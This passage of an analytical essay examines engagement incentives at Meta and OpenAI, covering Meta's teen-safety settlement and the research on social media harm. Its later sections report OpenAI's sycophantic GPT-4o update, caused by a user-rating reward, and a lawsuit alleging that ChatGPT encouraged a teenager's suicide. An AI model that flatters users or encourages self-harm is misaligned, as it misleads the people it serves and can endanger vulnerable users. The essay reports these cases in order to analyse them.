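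The guaranteed payment is spread over ten years, so it comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. Unlike the coal tax, it doesn't rise with the harmful activity, because Meta owes the same amount however much time teenagers spend on Instagram. The money may deter other companies, but any change in Meta's own feeds will have to come from the design rules and from fear of further lawsuits, which individuals and school districts can still bring. The states' case concerned children and teenagers, so the settlement does little about how the ranking of posts may affect politics.

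### Why part of the deal depends on rivals

Meta argues that when teenagers reach a limit on one app, they move to another. Suppose a limit cuts a teenager's Instagram use by an hour a day, and 45 minutes of that hour goes to TikTok. The teenager's total use falls by only 15 minutes, while Meta loses an hour of advertising and TikTok gains most of it. A company that expects this has little reason to act first, even if its managers would prefer every app to have a limit. In the rule drawn from Grace's argument, d, the chance that holding back makes a difference, would be a quarter in this example. It would be higher if TikTok had the same limit.

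A condition on rivals addresses this. Meta accepts moderate limits now and promises stricter ones once its competitors can't profit from them. The condition also gives the states a reason to pursue those competitors, since the extra money averages nearly $100 million for each attorney general in the joint settlement.

The number of teenagers who would switch apps is uncertain, and Meta has an interest in a high estimate. When Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook, the adults spent some of the freed time with friends and family or watching television instead of using other apps. Teenagers in 2026 may behave differently because TikTok is much more like Instagram than television is.

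YouTube and TikTok would also get nothing under the clause for agreeing, and each would have to make a matching payment. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the condition would ever take effect, because neither company was a party to the case. The lawyers answered that some states were already suing the two companies and others were considering laws with similar requirements.

*A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) describes a settlement that TikTok reached with Alabama alone, about a month after Meta's settlement. TikTok pays $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's, so the states might end up with a common standard lower than the one Meta accepted.

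Keller also objects to the method. She has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors. If a legislature passed such rules, US courts would strike down many of them as violations of free speech. A private settlement avoids that test, and the users it affects, including children, have no chance to challenge it. The objection is serious because a rule that binds every company solves the competition problem even if it is a bad rule, and a large company may favour a rule whose costs it can afford more easily than a small rival can.

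### Whether the science supports the courts

Many researchers doubt that social media harms teenagers as much as these cases imply. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

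Critics also dispute the word "addiction". In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) found that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Calling a strong habit an addiction may make people feel less able to change it.

The jury, however, had to decide whether two companies had harmed one woman, and a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If social media lowered the well-being of 2% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which most studies could not distinguish from zero. Among 20 million teenagers, 400,000 would be much worse off. The surveys can neither confirm this nor rule it out. A juror has to judge from one person's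 history, where it is very hard to tell whether heavy use caused the depression or the depression caused the heavy use.

The critics have a stronger argument against the settlement than against the verdict, because the settlement restricts nearly every teenager in the participating states. The limit may be a small loss for those who use Instagram happily for three hours a day.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about "Project Mercury", a 2020 study in which Meta's researchers and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta then ended the research. The company says it did so because the method was flawed. That may be right, since people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. But the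 question was important, so Meta had reason to run a better study. The filings came from lawyers who were suing Meta, so they too contain selected evidence.

The settlement may help, because it requires Meta to fund an independent research foundation and share the data of users who consent. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. If Meta doesn't introduce the limits there, researchers could compare teenagers in those two states with similar teenagers elsewhere before and after the limits begin. With only two states outside the settlement, they would probably detect only a large effect.

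### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI was much faster to correct GPT-4o in April 2025. It finished releasing the flattering version on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The company said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly.

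OpenAI could act quickly in this case because users were posting ridiculous examples of the flattery and it still had the previous version to go back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that users in the company's tests had been more likely to come back daily to the flattering version. OpenAI therefore probably gave up some use, but it had seen that extra use for only three days, and no team had yet set targets that depended on it.

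The withdrawal also left the milder problem in place. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users who wanted it back may have been right about what was good for them, since some found it a real comfort. Still, their protests count against the expectation that customers will punish sycophancy.

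In the month GPT-4o returned, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. OpenAI denies responsibility. Whatever the court decides, harm that develops in private conversations doesn't produce the public ridicule that ended the April update.

### Advertising and daily users in chatbots

How a chatbot company makes money affects how much it gains from engagement. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays the same for 100 messages as for 1,000, and each additional message adds to the company's computing costs. The company wants the subscriber to renew, but it has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. If the company shows adverts, a longer conversation can bring in more money than it costs.

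OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for users of the free and cheapest paid versions. It promised that adverts would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic said in the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of adverts. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over the decision, argued in the New York Times that Facebook had also begun with good promises and that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own. Testing her prediction would require internal records like Haugen's.

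A company can keep a promise about time spent and still pursue other targets. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time or clicks than about whether users got what they came for, but that it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Denton and colleagues criticise the use of return visits as a weak proxy in recommendation systems.

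OpenAI has begun to measure some harms as well. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. This is an improvement on April, when no release test covered sycophancy. But the tests evaluate a model's replies, so they don't show whether users have fewer friends a year later.

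### How quickly companies corrected themselves

These cases suggest that companies correct visible, embarrassing harms faster than gradual, profitable ones. The flattering update and Facebook's boost to reshares fit this pattern, but two of the other cases don't.

| Problem | Early warning | Main correction | Effect of the correction on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | April 2025 | Three days after release | Probably a small fall |
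| Points for angry reactions | 2017 | September 2020 | None that Facebook detected |
| Boost for posts likely to be reshared | April 2020 or before | Partial, 2020 to 2021 | Managers feared a fall |
| Heavy use of Instagram by teenagers | September 2021 or before | August 2026 | Probably a fall |

Public embarrassment alone was evidently not enough to make Meta adopt a remedy that meant teenagers would use Instagram less. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research in which about one in three teenage girls who already had body-image problems said Instagram made those problems worse. Meta answered that many other girls found it helpful. In 2024 it introduced accounts for teenagers that reminded them to stop after an hour but let them carry on. In 2026, five years after the leak and during a trial, it accepted a limit that only a parent can lift.

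The angry emoji is an exception of the opposite kind, because Facebook was slow to make the fix even though it lost nothing by it. Facebook's decision in 2017 to give up 50 million hours of use a day is also hard to reconcile with the pattern, because the company acted without a court order and knew that use would fall. Zuckerberg argued that healthier use would be better for the business in the long run, which is the kind of foresight Ngo expects from companies.

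The engagement a company expects to lose from a fix seems to explain these delays better than publicity does, and that expectation can be wrong. If Facebook had given the angry emoji no weight in a small share of feeds for a few weeks in 2017, it could have learned that weighting the emoji did not increase engagement. A regulator that required companies to run such tests and publish the results would sometimes find improvements that did not reduce engagement. Where a test did show a loss, as with the posts that users considered bad for the world, the regulator would know how much engagement the company was protecting.
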